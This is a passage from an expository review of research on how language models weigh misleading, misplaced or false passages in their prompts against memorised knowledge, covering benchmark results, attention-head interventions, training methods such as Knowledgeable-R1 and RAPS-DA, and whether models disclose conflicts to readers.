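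They checked for unstable answers by reordering the answer options on a sample of 200 questions. Only 62% of the answers that had been right without a passage were right in all three orders. Among these more stable answers, the lure rate was 17.6% with a misplaced passage (9.5% without OLMo) and still 57.9% with a false one (56.3% without OLMo). So for facts the other five models have reliably learned, a true statement about something else probably makes them choose the lure about one time in ten, and a false statement more than half the time.

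Larger models can make the same mistake. In *TruthTrap*, Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including versions of GPT-4o and Claude, on 1,000 questions about Iran in English and Farsi. Each question came with a true hint about something slightly different. One question asks which country the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife came from. She was Swiss, but the hint describes his marriage to a German student in 1931. The hints reduced accuracy by 25% on average, and the most difficult ones shared a person, institution or year with the correct explanation. However, the prompt introduced every hint with "Here is a piece of information", which implies that the hint is relevant. The study also had no matching false hints for comparison.

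### When the correct passage is there too

Retrieval systems usually supply several passages, so Wang and colleagues also paired each misleading passage with the correct one. They used the known questions that a model also answered correctly with the correct passage alone, which was over 99% of them. The results, in per cent, were:

| Passages, in order | Right | Lure | Abstained | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
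| Correct, misplaced | 99.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Misplaced, correct | 98.3 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Correct, false | 95.2 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| False, correct | 58.9 | 38.1 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

Averaged over both orders, the lure rate was 0.9% with the misplaced passage and 21.0% with the false one. The correct and misplaced passages don't contradict each other, and the models had little trouble finding the one with the right date or place. Last year's figure in a set of search results is therefore mainly a problem when this year's is missing, at least if the passages are short and clearly dated.

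The false passage contradicts the correct one, and nothing else in the prompt shows which is right. A model can use its memory to choose, but the order of the passages often mattered more. Qwen3-14B picked the lure on 0.4% of questions when the correct passage came first and on 51.5% when the false one came first. All six models did worse with the false passage first.

This could be a problem for search systems that put the highest-ranked page first, because a false page at the top could outweigh a correct one below it. But the passages followed the question and the options, so the first passage was also closest to the question, and its advantage may come from that closeness rather than from being first. If the question had come last, the second passage would have been closest. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, Llama2-7B favoured whichever passage came last, so the direction of the effect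 varies between models or prompt layouts.

### Knowing that a passage doesn't apply

To test whether models overlook the wrong date or place, Wang and colleagues asked them in a separate prompt whether each passage was about the same thing as the question. On the 200 sampled questions, the models accepted all the correct passages. They also accepted 96% of the false ones, correctly, since a false passage still has the right subject. They recognised only 62.4% of the misplaced passages as not applicable, with Gemma recognising 97% and Llama about a third.

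When the models misjudged a misplaced passage as applicable, they picked the lure on 66.1% of the known questions. They still picked it on 20.3% of the known questions where they had correctly judged that the passage didn't apply. OLMo again accounts for much of the latter rate, picking the lure on 62.3% of these questions, compared with an average of 12% for the other five models.

The models judged the passage in one prompt and answered the question in another, so they may not have detected the mismatch while answering. An operator could prompt a model to check each passage before answering, but this experiment didn't test whether that helps.

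### An instruction that mostly produces abstentions

Wang and colleagues did test an instruction to answer only from passages that apply to the exact question. It told models not to correct the passages with outside knowledge, and to choose "Insufficient information" if the applicable passages were missing or contradictory. In per cent:

| Passages | Right, wrong, abstained (ordinary prompt) | Right, wrong, abstained (with instruction) |
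|---|---|---|
| Misplaced | 56.8, 31.0, 12.2 | 7.0, 15.2, 77.9 |
| False | 17.9, 75.7, 6.4 | 13.9, 72.9, 13.2 |
| Correct | 98.7, 1.2, 0.2 | 91.3, 7.9, 0.8 |
| Misplaced and correct | 98.8, 1.1, 0.0 | 93.8, 4.1, 2.0 |
| False and correct | 77.1, 21.2, 1.7 | 42.3, 13.3, 44.5 |

With a misplaced passage alone, the instruction not to use outside knowledge halved the number of wrong answers but also removed nearly all the right ones, because a model that followed it had nothing to answer from. Ying and colleagues had seen a milder version of this side effect in KRE, where warnings about misleading passages led to more invalid replies.

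On Pham Van and Tran's scoring (right answers minus wrong ones), the instruction made the result worse in every row. With the misplaced passage alone, the score fell from +26 to −8 per hundred questions. The models lost about 50 right answers and avoided 16 wrong ones, so the instruction would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did more than three times as much harm as a right one did good. This may be true of drug doses, but hardly of film trivia. The calculation somewhat understates the instruction's value, because every row except the one for the correct passage alone includes only questions that the models had already answered correctly, and abstaining loses no right answers on questions a model can't answer.

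The row for the correct passage alone is harder to explain. The models lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy but hardly abstained any more often, so most of the lost correct answers became wrong ones. The two smaller Qwen3 models accounted for most of the drop, and the long instruction may have confused them.

With the instruction, Gemma abstained on 99.4% of contradictory passages and the largest Qwen3 model on 7.2%. The lure rate alone would make the instruction look like a success. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting right, misled and abstaining answers together.

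### Examples of a rule that doesn't hold

Prompts often include worked examples to show a model what to do, and models are good at inferring the rule behind them, an ability called *in-context learning*. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the rule is wrong. Their test, FakeContext-Bench, has 700 false theories from seven subjects, including physics, biology and history. They took 200 from pseudoscience on the internet and made up the other 500 in the same style. Five versions of each theory give 3,500 questions.

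In one, the user claims to have discovered that every moving object has a "motion force", equal to its mass times its final velocity divided by the time. Three examples follow the formula. One describes a 2 kg object that accelerates from 10 to 15 metres per second in 5 seconds, and gives the answer as 2 × 15 / 5 = 6. The prompt then asks for the actual average net force on a 4 kg object that goes from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The user's formula gives 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons, but the correct calculation uses the change in velocity and gives 4 × (18 − 12) / 3 = 8 newtons.

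The *Reality Rate* is the share of real-world answers among the replies that give either the real-world answer or the theory's answer. It leaves out all other replies. Li and colleagues published these results for six models available by September 2026:

| Model | Real-world answer | Theory's answer | Other | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.6% | 40.4% | 10.0% | 55.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.3% | 49.7% | 10.0% | 44.8% |
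| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.2% | 53.2% | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.4% | 54.5% | 8.1% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.4% | 56.5% | 10.1% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9% | 81.9% | 5.2% | 13.6% |

These models can surely calculate a force, so the low scores must come from how they interpret the prompt, but it is less clear that they misinterpret it. The user says that the motion force *is* the object's "actual average net force" and then asks for the "actual average net force". A model that replies 24 may have treated the question as a fourth exercise of the same kind. A helpful reply would give 24 under the user's formula and point out that the formula is wrong.

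The scoring program could easily mark such a reply wrong, however. If both answers appear in the part of the reply that the program treats as the conclusion, it counts whichever comes last, so it would score "The force is 8 N, not the 24 N your formula gives" as accepting the theory. A human annotator checked 100 replies that contained both answers. The program agreed with the annotator on all 43 replies that settled on the theory's answer, but on only 47 of the 54 that settled on the real one. The true Reality Rates are probably somewhat higher than the published ones, especially for models that give long explanations.

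Like Jeripity Venkata's test, FakeContext-Bench has no questions on which the prompt is right, so a model that ignored every example would score 100%.

The examples misled models more than the theory did. In Qwen3 base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, removing the examples raised the Reality Rate by an average of 30 percentage points, while removing only the statement of the theory raised it by 8. Removing both raised it by 44 points, to roughly 70%, so these models were still wrong about 30% of the time without any misleading text.

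### Does size help?

In tests by Li and colleagues, larger Qwen3 base models were much better at learning from examples but no better at resisting misleading ones. Between the models with 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, accuracy on an ordinary test of in-context learning rose from 44.9% to 72.3%, while the Reality Rate fell from 27.6% to 24.1%. Li and colleagues report that resistance declined with size, but that decline depends on the largest model alone, because the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 27.7% and 27.5%.

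*Symbol tuning* provides better evidence that the two abilities can conflict. It trains a model to rely on examples by replacing meaningful labels with arbitrary symbols. This raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on the ordinary test to 77.2% and lowered its Reality Rate to 8.3%.

Larger models can also resist one kind of misleading text better and another kind worse. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, tested seven older models from the Cerebras-GPT family. They measured how much putting a word in the prompt raised the model's score for that word as the next token. When the word was a false answer, as in "The capital of Germany is Munich", the increase fell from 9.69 in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest (13 billion parameters). When it was a stray word such as "Calculator", the increase rose from 0.82 to 1.97. An increase of 2.30 multiplies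 a word's odds against any other word by about ten if the other word's score stays the same.

They suggest that larger models are better both at rejecting statements that contradict what they know and at reproducing patterns in the prompt. These two abilities work against each other in FakeContext-Bench, which may be why model size made so little difference there.

### Text with no bearing on the question

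Some of the answers that models lose after a misleading passage might have changed with any extra text. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four standard tests. They asked each question 20 times with this text and 20 times without. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on every test.

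Accuracy on individual questions changed much more, with gains on some cancelling out losses on others. On the tenth of questions with the largest drops, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by 4 to 12 points, depending on the test, and Mistral-Large-3's fell by about 50 points on three of the four tests. The affected questions differed from model to model, and even ten tokens of nonsense affected some models. Reasoning briefly before answering made GPT-5.4 much more stable, but its accuracy on some questions still fell a lot.

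This instability can't explain much of the MisleadQA result. If a misplaced passage had only made answers less stable, the models should also have picked the other two wrong options more often, but those made up only 1.7% of their answers, compared with 29.3% for the lure.

Irrelevant text does more harm when it resembles something useful. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on eleven sets of tasks and report that its average score fell by 9.0% with a random document in the prompt, 19.6% with a random chat history and 38.3% with distracting text written for each question. They used the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest scores. An ordinary average of the same results gives drops of 7.5%, 16.1% and 28.9%.

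Prompts often include retrieved documents that lack the answer. In the technical report for a base model, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), such documents cut scores on factual questions by 30–40%, and training on similar cases reduced the loss to 10%. Models seem less vulnerable on logic puzzles. Most of the open models in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) stayed accurate with 32 irrelevant rules added to the prompt.

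A true statement about something else can even help. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model completing "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" first lowered the score for Berlin by 1.1, on the same scale as before, but "The capital of France is Paris" raised it by 1.8. The sentence about France works as an example of the task, and this time the example follows the correct rule.

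## What happens inside the model, and how the balance can be changed

Most of the experiments so far changed the prompt and recorded the answer. Since 2023, researchers have also changed single components inside models with downloadable weights, to see whether the model switches between answering from memory and answering from the prompt. Their standard test prompt states a false capital: "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The model can recall Warsaw or copy London, and each answer is a single word that researchers can trace through the model's calculations.

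### Two routes to the answer

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two kinds of component. *Attention heads* move information between positions in the text. A head compares its own position with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds up what it reads from them in those proportions. *Feed-forward blocks* (the MLP layers mentioned at the start) work on one position at a time. Each layer adds its results to the vector that came in:

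new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to score every possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities. Because this vector is a sum, researchers can estimate how much each head added to the score for Warsaw and to the score for London.

Copying "London" takes fewer steps than recalling "Warsaw". To copy "London", an attention head at the final position gives a high weight to the word in the first sentence and copies it. To recall "Warsaw", feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers first add facts about Poland to the vector at the word "Poland", and heads in later layers then carry the capital to the final position.

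*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identifies two heads in the smallest GPT-2 model that carry the country's name to the final position. One of them can also turn countries into capitals, since its weights produce some capital cities when given only the initial vector for a country's name. The other can't do this and is also active in tasks that depend only on the prompt, so a head that helps with recall may have other functions even in this very small model.

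### Rescaling one head

The capitals test comes from Yu, Merullo and Pavlick's *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023). They paired 248 countries with each other's capitals, which gave 62,992 prompts, and did most of their work on Pythia-1.4b, a model with 24 layers of 16 heads. For each of the 384 heads, they calculated how much its output raised the score of the memorised city compared with the city in the prompt. They used 200 examples, of which the model had answered half from memory and half from the prompt.

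Some heads consistently favoured either memory or the prompt. Yu and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the strongest memory head and the strongest in-context head each by a constant. The best constant for suppressing memory was −0.7. On the full set of prompts, this single change raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and cut the share of memorised answers from 43% to 4%.

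Only 43% of the original answers came from memory, so at least 17 points of this 60-point gain must have come from replies that had named neither city. The change therefore did more than switch the model from one source to the other. A negative constant also reverses the head's effect instead of removing it, so the head now lowers Warsaw's score. The experiment shows that this head can control the answer, but not how much of Warsaw's score the head normally supplies.

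Pushing the model towards memory was harder. Amplifying the memory head raised the share of memorised answers only from 43% to about 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that facts also depend on the feed-forward blocks, which they had not changed.

The head that Yu and colleagues found is specialized for geography. It supplies capitals rather than acting as a general switch between memory and context. The tokens it promotes most strongly are largely place names, and the same rescaling failed on CounterFact, a set of facts from many subjects. Answers from memory and answers from the prompt both became rarer on that set, and invalid answers became more common.

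### Blocking and removing connections

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced how information moves through two slightly larger models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They tested each model only on countries whose capitals it had learned, disabling components and measuring how the probability of its answer changed. Disabling feed-forward blocks had a large effect in the early layers and almost none in the late ones. Attention in the middle and late layers was crucial for the final position.

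They next stopped the final position from reading particular words. The order in which blocking different words had an effect suggests that the model first collects what the question asks for (a capital), then whose capital it is (Poland's), and finally an answer. When the model was answering from memory, hiding "London" made the memorised answer more likely, but hiding "Poland" in the false sentence made that answer less likely. So the false sentence also helped the model recall the correct answer, because it mentioned the country.

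When the prompt contained a true sentence followed by a false one, GPT-2 XL gave the memorised answer 97.6% of the time, but it copied that answer from the true sentence instead of recalling it. This copying may partly explain the confirmation bias that Xie and colleagues described.

To find the heads responsible, Jin and colleagues used a technique called *path patching*:

1. They ran the model on the normal prompt and saved what every head produced.
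2. They ran it again with an unknown-word symbol in place of "London".
3. They repeated the normal run with every head's output fixed, except that one head received its output from the second run. The change in the gap between London and Warsaw gave that head's importance.

They called the heads that promote Warsaw *memory heads* and those that promote London *context heads*, and removed each group separately by setting its output to zero. Across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, removing context heads raised the average share of memorised answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the average share of answers that followed the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

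Asking for the same thing in the prompt worked badly on models that had not been trained to follow instructions. When Jin and colleagues told GPT-2 XL to rely on its memory, the rate at which it gave the memorised answer fell from 59.2% to 12.5%. Ying and colleagues' role instructions had at least moved GPT-4 in the intended direction.

Heads chosen using capitals also worked on other relations, though less well. In GPT-2 XL, the share of memorised answers rose from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages and from 41.5% to 53.1% for continents. All these relations are geographical, so they only weakly test whether the heads serve memory in general. Jin and colleagues also warned that the heads may have other functions, and that they had not measured what else a model loses without them.

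### Heads that change sides

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, repeated the capitals test with a fluent passage in place of the single false sentence. In Gemma-2b, they picked the four heads whose removal had most increased the probability of the city in a false sentence, and removed the same heads when the prompt contained a false passage. The probability changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

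| Head removed (layer, number) | False sentence | False passage |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +18 | +4 |
| 15, 6 | +16 | +8 |
| 9, 3 | +13 | −17 |
| 13, 5 | +11 | −13 |

With the single sentence, all four heads behave like memory heads in Jin and colleagues' sense, since removing them favors London. (Li, Chen and Tong call them context heads, which seems to be a mistake.) With the passage, two of the four promote London, even though their weights are unchanged. A head's output depends on the vectors it receives, and a longer false text changes those vectors before they reach the head.

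Useful changes also interfered with each other. With a false passage in the prompt, Gemma gave the memorised capital a probability of 0.03. The best single removal raised this to 0.12 and the best three together raised it to 0.24, but the best ten together raised it to only 0.14.

A small mathematical model in the same paper explains how this can happen. It has two layers with one head each, and it learns both to recall facts and to copy a word that followed an earlier trigger. The second head ends up doing both jobs. When a prompt calls for both, the model gives the remembered fact if

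exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄,

and otherwise copies. C₁ and C₂ measure how strongly the head attends to the word it could copy and to the subject of the fact, while C₃ and C₄ measure how strongly it then promotes each answer. Removing the first head disables copying, so the second now recalls the fact. But a researcher who had tested the heads one at a time would have classed both as context heads and removed the second as well, losing the fact with it.

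Their remedy, JuICE (Just Run Twice), first selects heads that don't hurt in any type of conflict. It then runs the model once without changes and saves what those heads produce. In a second run, it adds a positive or negative multiple of the saved outputs, so that a change in an early layer can't spoil the correction in a later one. Four examples are enough to choose the heads. On six kinds of fact, from capitals to company founders, Gemma-2b gave the right answer this often, in per cent:

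| Method | No false text | False sentence | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Prompt to use memory | 78.1 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
| Jin and colleagues' removal of heads | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| JuICE with a single run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |

Removing heads lowered the model's score by 17 points on questions with no false text, so the side effects that Jin and colleagues worried about were real. JuICE avoided them, and it worked on facts about company founders and book authors even though its heads were chosen using only facts about capitals. That is stronger evidence that the components are general than a transfer from capitals to continents.

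But all the text in this test was false, so ignoring it was always correct. JuICE's scores of 73% to 75% are slightly below the 78.1% that Gemma gets with the text deleted. Li, Chen and Tong also used a separate setting to make Gemma favour the context, which raised its average from 45.0% to 66.2% on five tests that count the context's answer as right. JuICE gives better control over which source the model favours, but the operator has to choose that source beforehand.

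### What survives other models and other wordings

In September 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues checked which of Yu and colleagues' findings hold more widely. They measured answers and probabilities but did not alter any heads. They confirmed across 31 models that larger ones tend to rely more on memory, with a rank correlation of 0.48 between size and memorised answers on capitals. Yu and colleagues had also found more memorised answers for countries that appear often in the training text. This held clearly in 17 of the 31 models, but not at all in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. Those two may have seen enough text to learn even obscure capitals well, or the general word frequencies that Fouilhé and colleagues had to use may be a poor guide to Qwen's training data.

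Further training after the main stage affected models differently. It raised the share of memorised capitals by 41.4 percentage points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3, but lowered it by 13.8 points in the Reasoning versions and by 10 points in Qwen3. These figures may not carry over to ordinary use, because all the models received plain text without the chat format that such versions are designed for.

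Replacing the false sentence with a coherent false passage was the most dependable way to make models follow the prompt. It worked in all 31, by a median of 19 points. Small changes to the prompt had effects that were just as large but much less regular:

| Change to the prompt | Model | Share preferring the city in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A paragraph on plant cells between the false sentence and the question | Pythia-2.8B | from 29% to 93% |
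| The same paragraph moved before the false sentence | Pythia-2.8B | from 93% to 41% |
| "is not London" in place of "is London" | Pythia-12B | from 51% to 9% |
| "is not London" in place of "is London" | Pythia-160M | from 96% to 97% |

In Ministral-3 Base 3B, the paragraph on plant cells instead lowered the share by 38.8 points. The smallest Pythia preferred London just as often when the prompt said it was not the capital, so it must have been responding to the word rather than the claim. Repeating the false sentence once pushed every Pythia model to between 85% and 97%.

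These results matter for the work on heads because Yu and colleagues selected heads using a single template, and Jin and colleagues mostly did the same. If a paragraph about plant cells can move a model from 29% to 93%, a head that dominates with one template may well have little effect with another. Fouilhé and colleagues also converted the vectors after each layer into provisional answers and found that the two cities separated decisively only in the second half of the network, which fits the finding that late heads deliver the answer.

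Specialised heads may also be less common in newer models. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found heads that specialise in either the remembered fact or the claim that contradicts it. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced this result in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B but found much less specialisation in Llama-3.1-8B.

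The contest may also begin earlier than Jin and colleagues thought. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models that accept both text and pictures a false fact, then asked about it, identifying the subject by either name or picture. Gemma-3-12B gave the memorised country 2% of the time when given a building's name, but 83% of the time when given a picture of the same building. The gap was smaller for most other kinds of question, and Gemma-3-27B mostly had none.

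To explain the gap, Paraselli and colleagues blocked attention from the subject's name to the false statement, and memorised answers became much more likely. When they then restored the feed-forward outputs from a normal run, most of that increase disappeared. Attention to the false statement had therefore been suppressing the feed-forward blocks that supply the fact. The model needs more layers to identify a picture, so the suppression comes too late. If the capitals test works in the same way, the false sentence adds London as a rival at the end and also weakens the recall of Warsaw earlier, because the model has already read the sentence when it processes the second "Poland".

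### Rewarding right answers from either source

Training can change the weights themselves, so that nobody needs to adjust heads while the model runs. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) presents such a method, Knowledgeable-R1, and tests it in five scenarios:

| Scenario | What the prompt contains | In the Polish example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | accurate passages | the capital is Warsaw |
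| Adversarial | fabricated passages | the capital is London |
| Self-contradicting | both kinds together | Warsaw in one passage, London in another |
| Irrelevant | documents that don't help | the history of Polish coal mining |
| Partly relevant | useful passages among distracting ones | one page on Warsaw among several on other cities |

The first three scenarios use questions from ConFiQA, a collection with true and fabricated passages. The fourth uses a licensing exam for Chinese pharmacists, and the fifth uses questions that take several facts to answer.

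Knowledgeable-R1 builds on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt and receives a reward for each correct one. Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

This fails when a false passage makes every answer in the group wrong. Suppose a model reads that the capital is London and answers London four times. All four rewards are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. Knowledgeable-R1 therefore also collects answers to the question without the passage. Suppose three of these are Warsaw and one is Kraków. In the pool of eight answers, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each Warsaw answer has an advantage of about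 +1.3 and each wrong answer about −0.8. Training then raises the probability of Warsaw with the false passage in the prompt, even though the model never gave that answer when it had the passage.

Two further rules determine how much memory counts. Answers written with the passage are also compared with each other, which slightly favours correct context when both sources are right. When a memorised answer has a negative advantage, the method multiplies that advantage by a factor β between 0.01 and 1, so that the model doesn't stop using memory too soon. The method adjusts β during training, but on ConFiQA it fell to 0.01 within eight steps and stayed there. From then on, the reward strongly favoured memory, because the model got full credit when falling back on memory was right and about a hundredth of the normal penalty when it was wrong.

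### Three teachers for one student

Following a true passage and rejecting a false one are opposite habits, and training on both at once can make them interfere. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Aware Peer Specialization for Robust RAG under Heterogeneous Knowledge Conflicts*, measured the interference by training three copies of Qwen2.5-7B on different scenarios. Their accuracy, in per cent, was:

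| Copy trained on | Correct and partly relevant text | Contradictory and irrelevant text | False text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and partly relevant text | 60.5 | 59.7 | 11.0 |
| Contradictory and irrelevant text | 57.7 | 77.7 | 30.5 |
| False text | 35.8 | 53.2 | 47.2 |

The copy trained on false text did better on false passages but much worse on useful ones, which is what a mere shift in preference looks like.

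Their method, RAPS-DA, uses the three copies as teachers for a fourth. The student writes its own answers, and the teacher for that scenario corrects it at every token. The size of the correction is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

D = Σ P(student) · ln [ P(student) / P(teacher) ]

Suppose that after the false sentence the student gives London 80% and Warsaw 20%. If the teacher for false text gives them 10% and 90%, D is about 1.36. A teacher trained to follow passages might give London 90%, and D would be only 0.04, so it would hardly correct the student. RAPS-DA also gives extra weight to tokens on which the student is confident but far from its teacher. Training starts on all tokens and gradually narrows to the half on which the teachers' predictions differ most. After training, the student runs without the teachers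 and is given no label for the scenario.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the five scenarios gave these scores, in per cent. Where a scenario has several sets of questions, the figure is their average:

| Scenario | Question only | Ordinary prompt | GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 | RAPS-DA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 28.0 | 68.8 | 78.3 | 77.2 | 85.7 |
| Adversarial | 28.0 | 10.9 | 24.2 | 36.9 | 48.1 |
| Self-contradicting | 29.7 | 59.5 | 75.3 | 76.3 | 87.3 |
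| Irrelevant | 64.5 | 62.2 | 66.5 | 67.6 | 69.9 |
| Partly relevant | 16.9 | 16.4 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 33.2 |

Both methods helped most with false passages. Knowledgeable-R1 gave up about a point on correct ones compared with GRPO, while RAPS-DA improved in every scenario. With contradictory passages, Knowledgeable-R1's lead over GRPO was only one point, and on Llama-3.1-8B it trailed by three. (The text of the paper claims a lead there, because it swaps the two Llama scores.)

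Keeping the teachers separate seems to matter. When Wang, Huang and colleagues averaged all three teachers instead of choosing one, accuracy on false passages fell to 15.0%. It was 26.1% when they chose the right teacher but treated all tokens alike.

### Better judgement or a new preference?

On KRE's scores, a mere shift towards memory would raise vulnerable robustness (VR), lower resilient robustness (RR) and leave factual robustness (FR) where it was. For the ConFiQA questions whose passages contain several conflicts, the published results allow the same scores to be worked out, with the known set fixed before training:

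| Qwen2.5-7B | VR | RR | FR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| GRPO | 46.5% | 72.2% | 59.4% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 79.6% | 69.1% | 74.3% |

Knowledgeable-R1 kept its known answers 33 points more often than GRPO and accepted corrections only 3 points less often. A change in how strongly the model prefers its memory to the prompt can't produce that result alone. Nor can it explain the results for RAPS-DA, which improved on both true and false passages.

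Some of the improvement does not come from choosing between sources, though. With false passages on these questions, Knowledgeable-R1 was right 37.3% of the time and GRPO 19.7%. About 9 points of that 17.6-point gap came from questions that the original model had got wrong without a passage. On these, neither the original model's memory nor the passage had the right answer, so choosing better between them could not have produced it. The model may have learned new facts from the true passages in its training data, or become better at recalling facts and giving them in the expected form. RAPS-DA's 48.1% on false passages is also well above the 28.0% that the untrained model scores with no passage. A fair comparison would use the trained model's score with no passage.

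The models may also have learned to recognise ConFiQA's fabrications. A student that has seen thousands of true and false passages from one collection can pick up differences in style that say nothing about truth in general. The test for this is a collection that played no part in training, and Wang, Huang and colleagues used ConflictQA, by Xie and colleagues, with true and false passages in equal numbers:

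| Qwen2.5-7B | ConFiQA, average of true and false passages | ConflictQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 39.9% | 34.3% |
| GRPO | 51.3% | 36.3% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 57.0% | 36.5% |
| RAPS-DA | 66.9% | 42.7% |

RAPS-DA's gain over the ordinary prompt shrank from 27 points to 8, and Knowledgeable-R1's shrank from 17 to 2, which is no better than plain GRPO. So RAPS-DA probably did teach the model some judgement that it can use elsewhere, while most of Knowledgeable-R1's gain seems specific to the material it trained on. But the ConflictQA figure is a single score, so RAPS-DA's 8 points could have come mostly from one kind of passage. Neither method has shown that a model can reject a false passage about something it never knew, which would require judging the passage on its merits.

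*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a different design that makes the judgement explicit. It gives the model three numbers along with the prompt: how closely the passage matches the question's subject, how factually consistent it is, and how likely the model is to know the answer itself. The first two come from a pair of trained encoders, one that groups sentences by topic and another that separates paraphrases of a fact from contradictions of it. Like RAPS-DA, the method brought gains in both directions. Compared with ordinary prompting, it cut the rate at which misleading passages overrode the model by 29.3 points and raised the rate at which the model filled gaps in its knowledge by 21.4.

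The factual number is hard to interpret because it compares the passage with the question, and "What is the capital of Poland?" states no fact that "London" could contradict. The encoder can give the false sentence a low score only if it has learned that the capital is Warsaw, or if false passages differ from true ones in some other way. For facts that neither the encoder nor the model has learned, this number can't supply the missing evidence, so the operator still needs to know how reliable the source is.

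## Does the model tell the reader about the conflict?

A model can tell its reader that sources disagree even when nobody can be sure which one is right. In November 2026, Luo, Rath and colleagues at the company Faculty AI published *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, which scores models on what they disclose as well as which side they choose.

### What the chosen letter hides

Suppose a nurse gives a model an article that recommends the wrong emergency procedure, then asks a multiple-choice question about it. There are four possible outcomes:

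| | The reply mentions the conflict | The reply doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Model keeps its learned answer | Right answer, and the nurse learns that the article is wrong | Right answer, but the nurse may go on trusting the article |
| Model adopts the article's answer | Wrong answer, with a reason to check it | Wrong answer, with no reason to doubt it |

A score based on the letter, such as vulnerable robustness (VR), can't distinguish the two replies in either row.

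A model can disclose such a conflict only if it has learned the right answer, and even then it may not. *When Helpfulness Backfires*, an earlier medical study, found that models didn't reliably resist requests for misinformation even when they had the knowledge to identify the flaw in the request.

### From 150 questions to 86

Luo and colleagues started with 150 psychology, economics and health questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of advanced knowledge. A language model discarded questions if none of the wrong options could support a credible argument that might matter to a real decision. It then picked the most believable wrong option for each of the 142 remaining questions. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B then answered each question repeatedly without a document. The researchers kept the 86 questions that every model got right at least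 80% of the time.

This filter largely removes the lucky guesses that made KRE hard to interpret, because a model guessing among four options would get at least four out of five attempts right less than 2% of the time. All five models are also tested on the same set of known facts, unlike the models tested on KRE. But the filter tends to keep facts that models have learned well, so they would probably adopt false answers more often on less familiar material.

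One of the questions describes an 18-year-old with a stab wound to the chest. He has very low blood pressure, swollen neck veins, normal breath sounds and inaudible heart sounds. These signs suggest that blood is compressing the heart, and the right next step is pericardiocentesis, which drains the sac around the heart. The wrong option is thoracentesis, which drains the space around the lungs.

A model wrote a confident argument for the wrong option, without knowing whether it was right. Its instructions banned words such as "counterintuitive" that might give the error away. Another model turned the argument into three documents:

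- The *casual* one is a post in the style of LinkedIn, with three sentences, an invented author and a count of reactions. For the stab wound, the author is a trauma surgeon.
- The *encyclopedic* one is a short article with at least five citations. The stab-wound article, 581 words long, explains away the normal breath sounds by warning that they can be deceptive at first.
- The *formal* one imitates a professional paper and has at least eight references.

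The same process, starting from the right answer, produced true documents for comparison.

Each document followed a one-sentence request, and the document stayed the same whether the request was low-stakes or high-stakes. For the stab wound document, the low-stakes request was to expand personal study notes, and the high-stakes request was to update an emergency department's trauma protocol. Stakes count as high when a particular audience will rely on the text, assuming it has been vetted, and the text comes through a channel with professional authority.

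### Silent and flagged adoption

Luo and colleagues first ran a multiple-choice test with the encyclopedic documents and no request. They added passages from ConflictQA and FaithEval, again keeping only questions that all five models could answer. Each model wrote two to four sentences of justification and then gave the letter of its answer.

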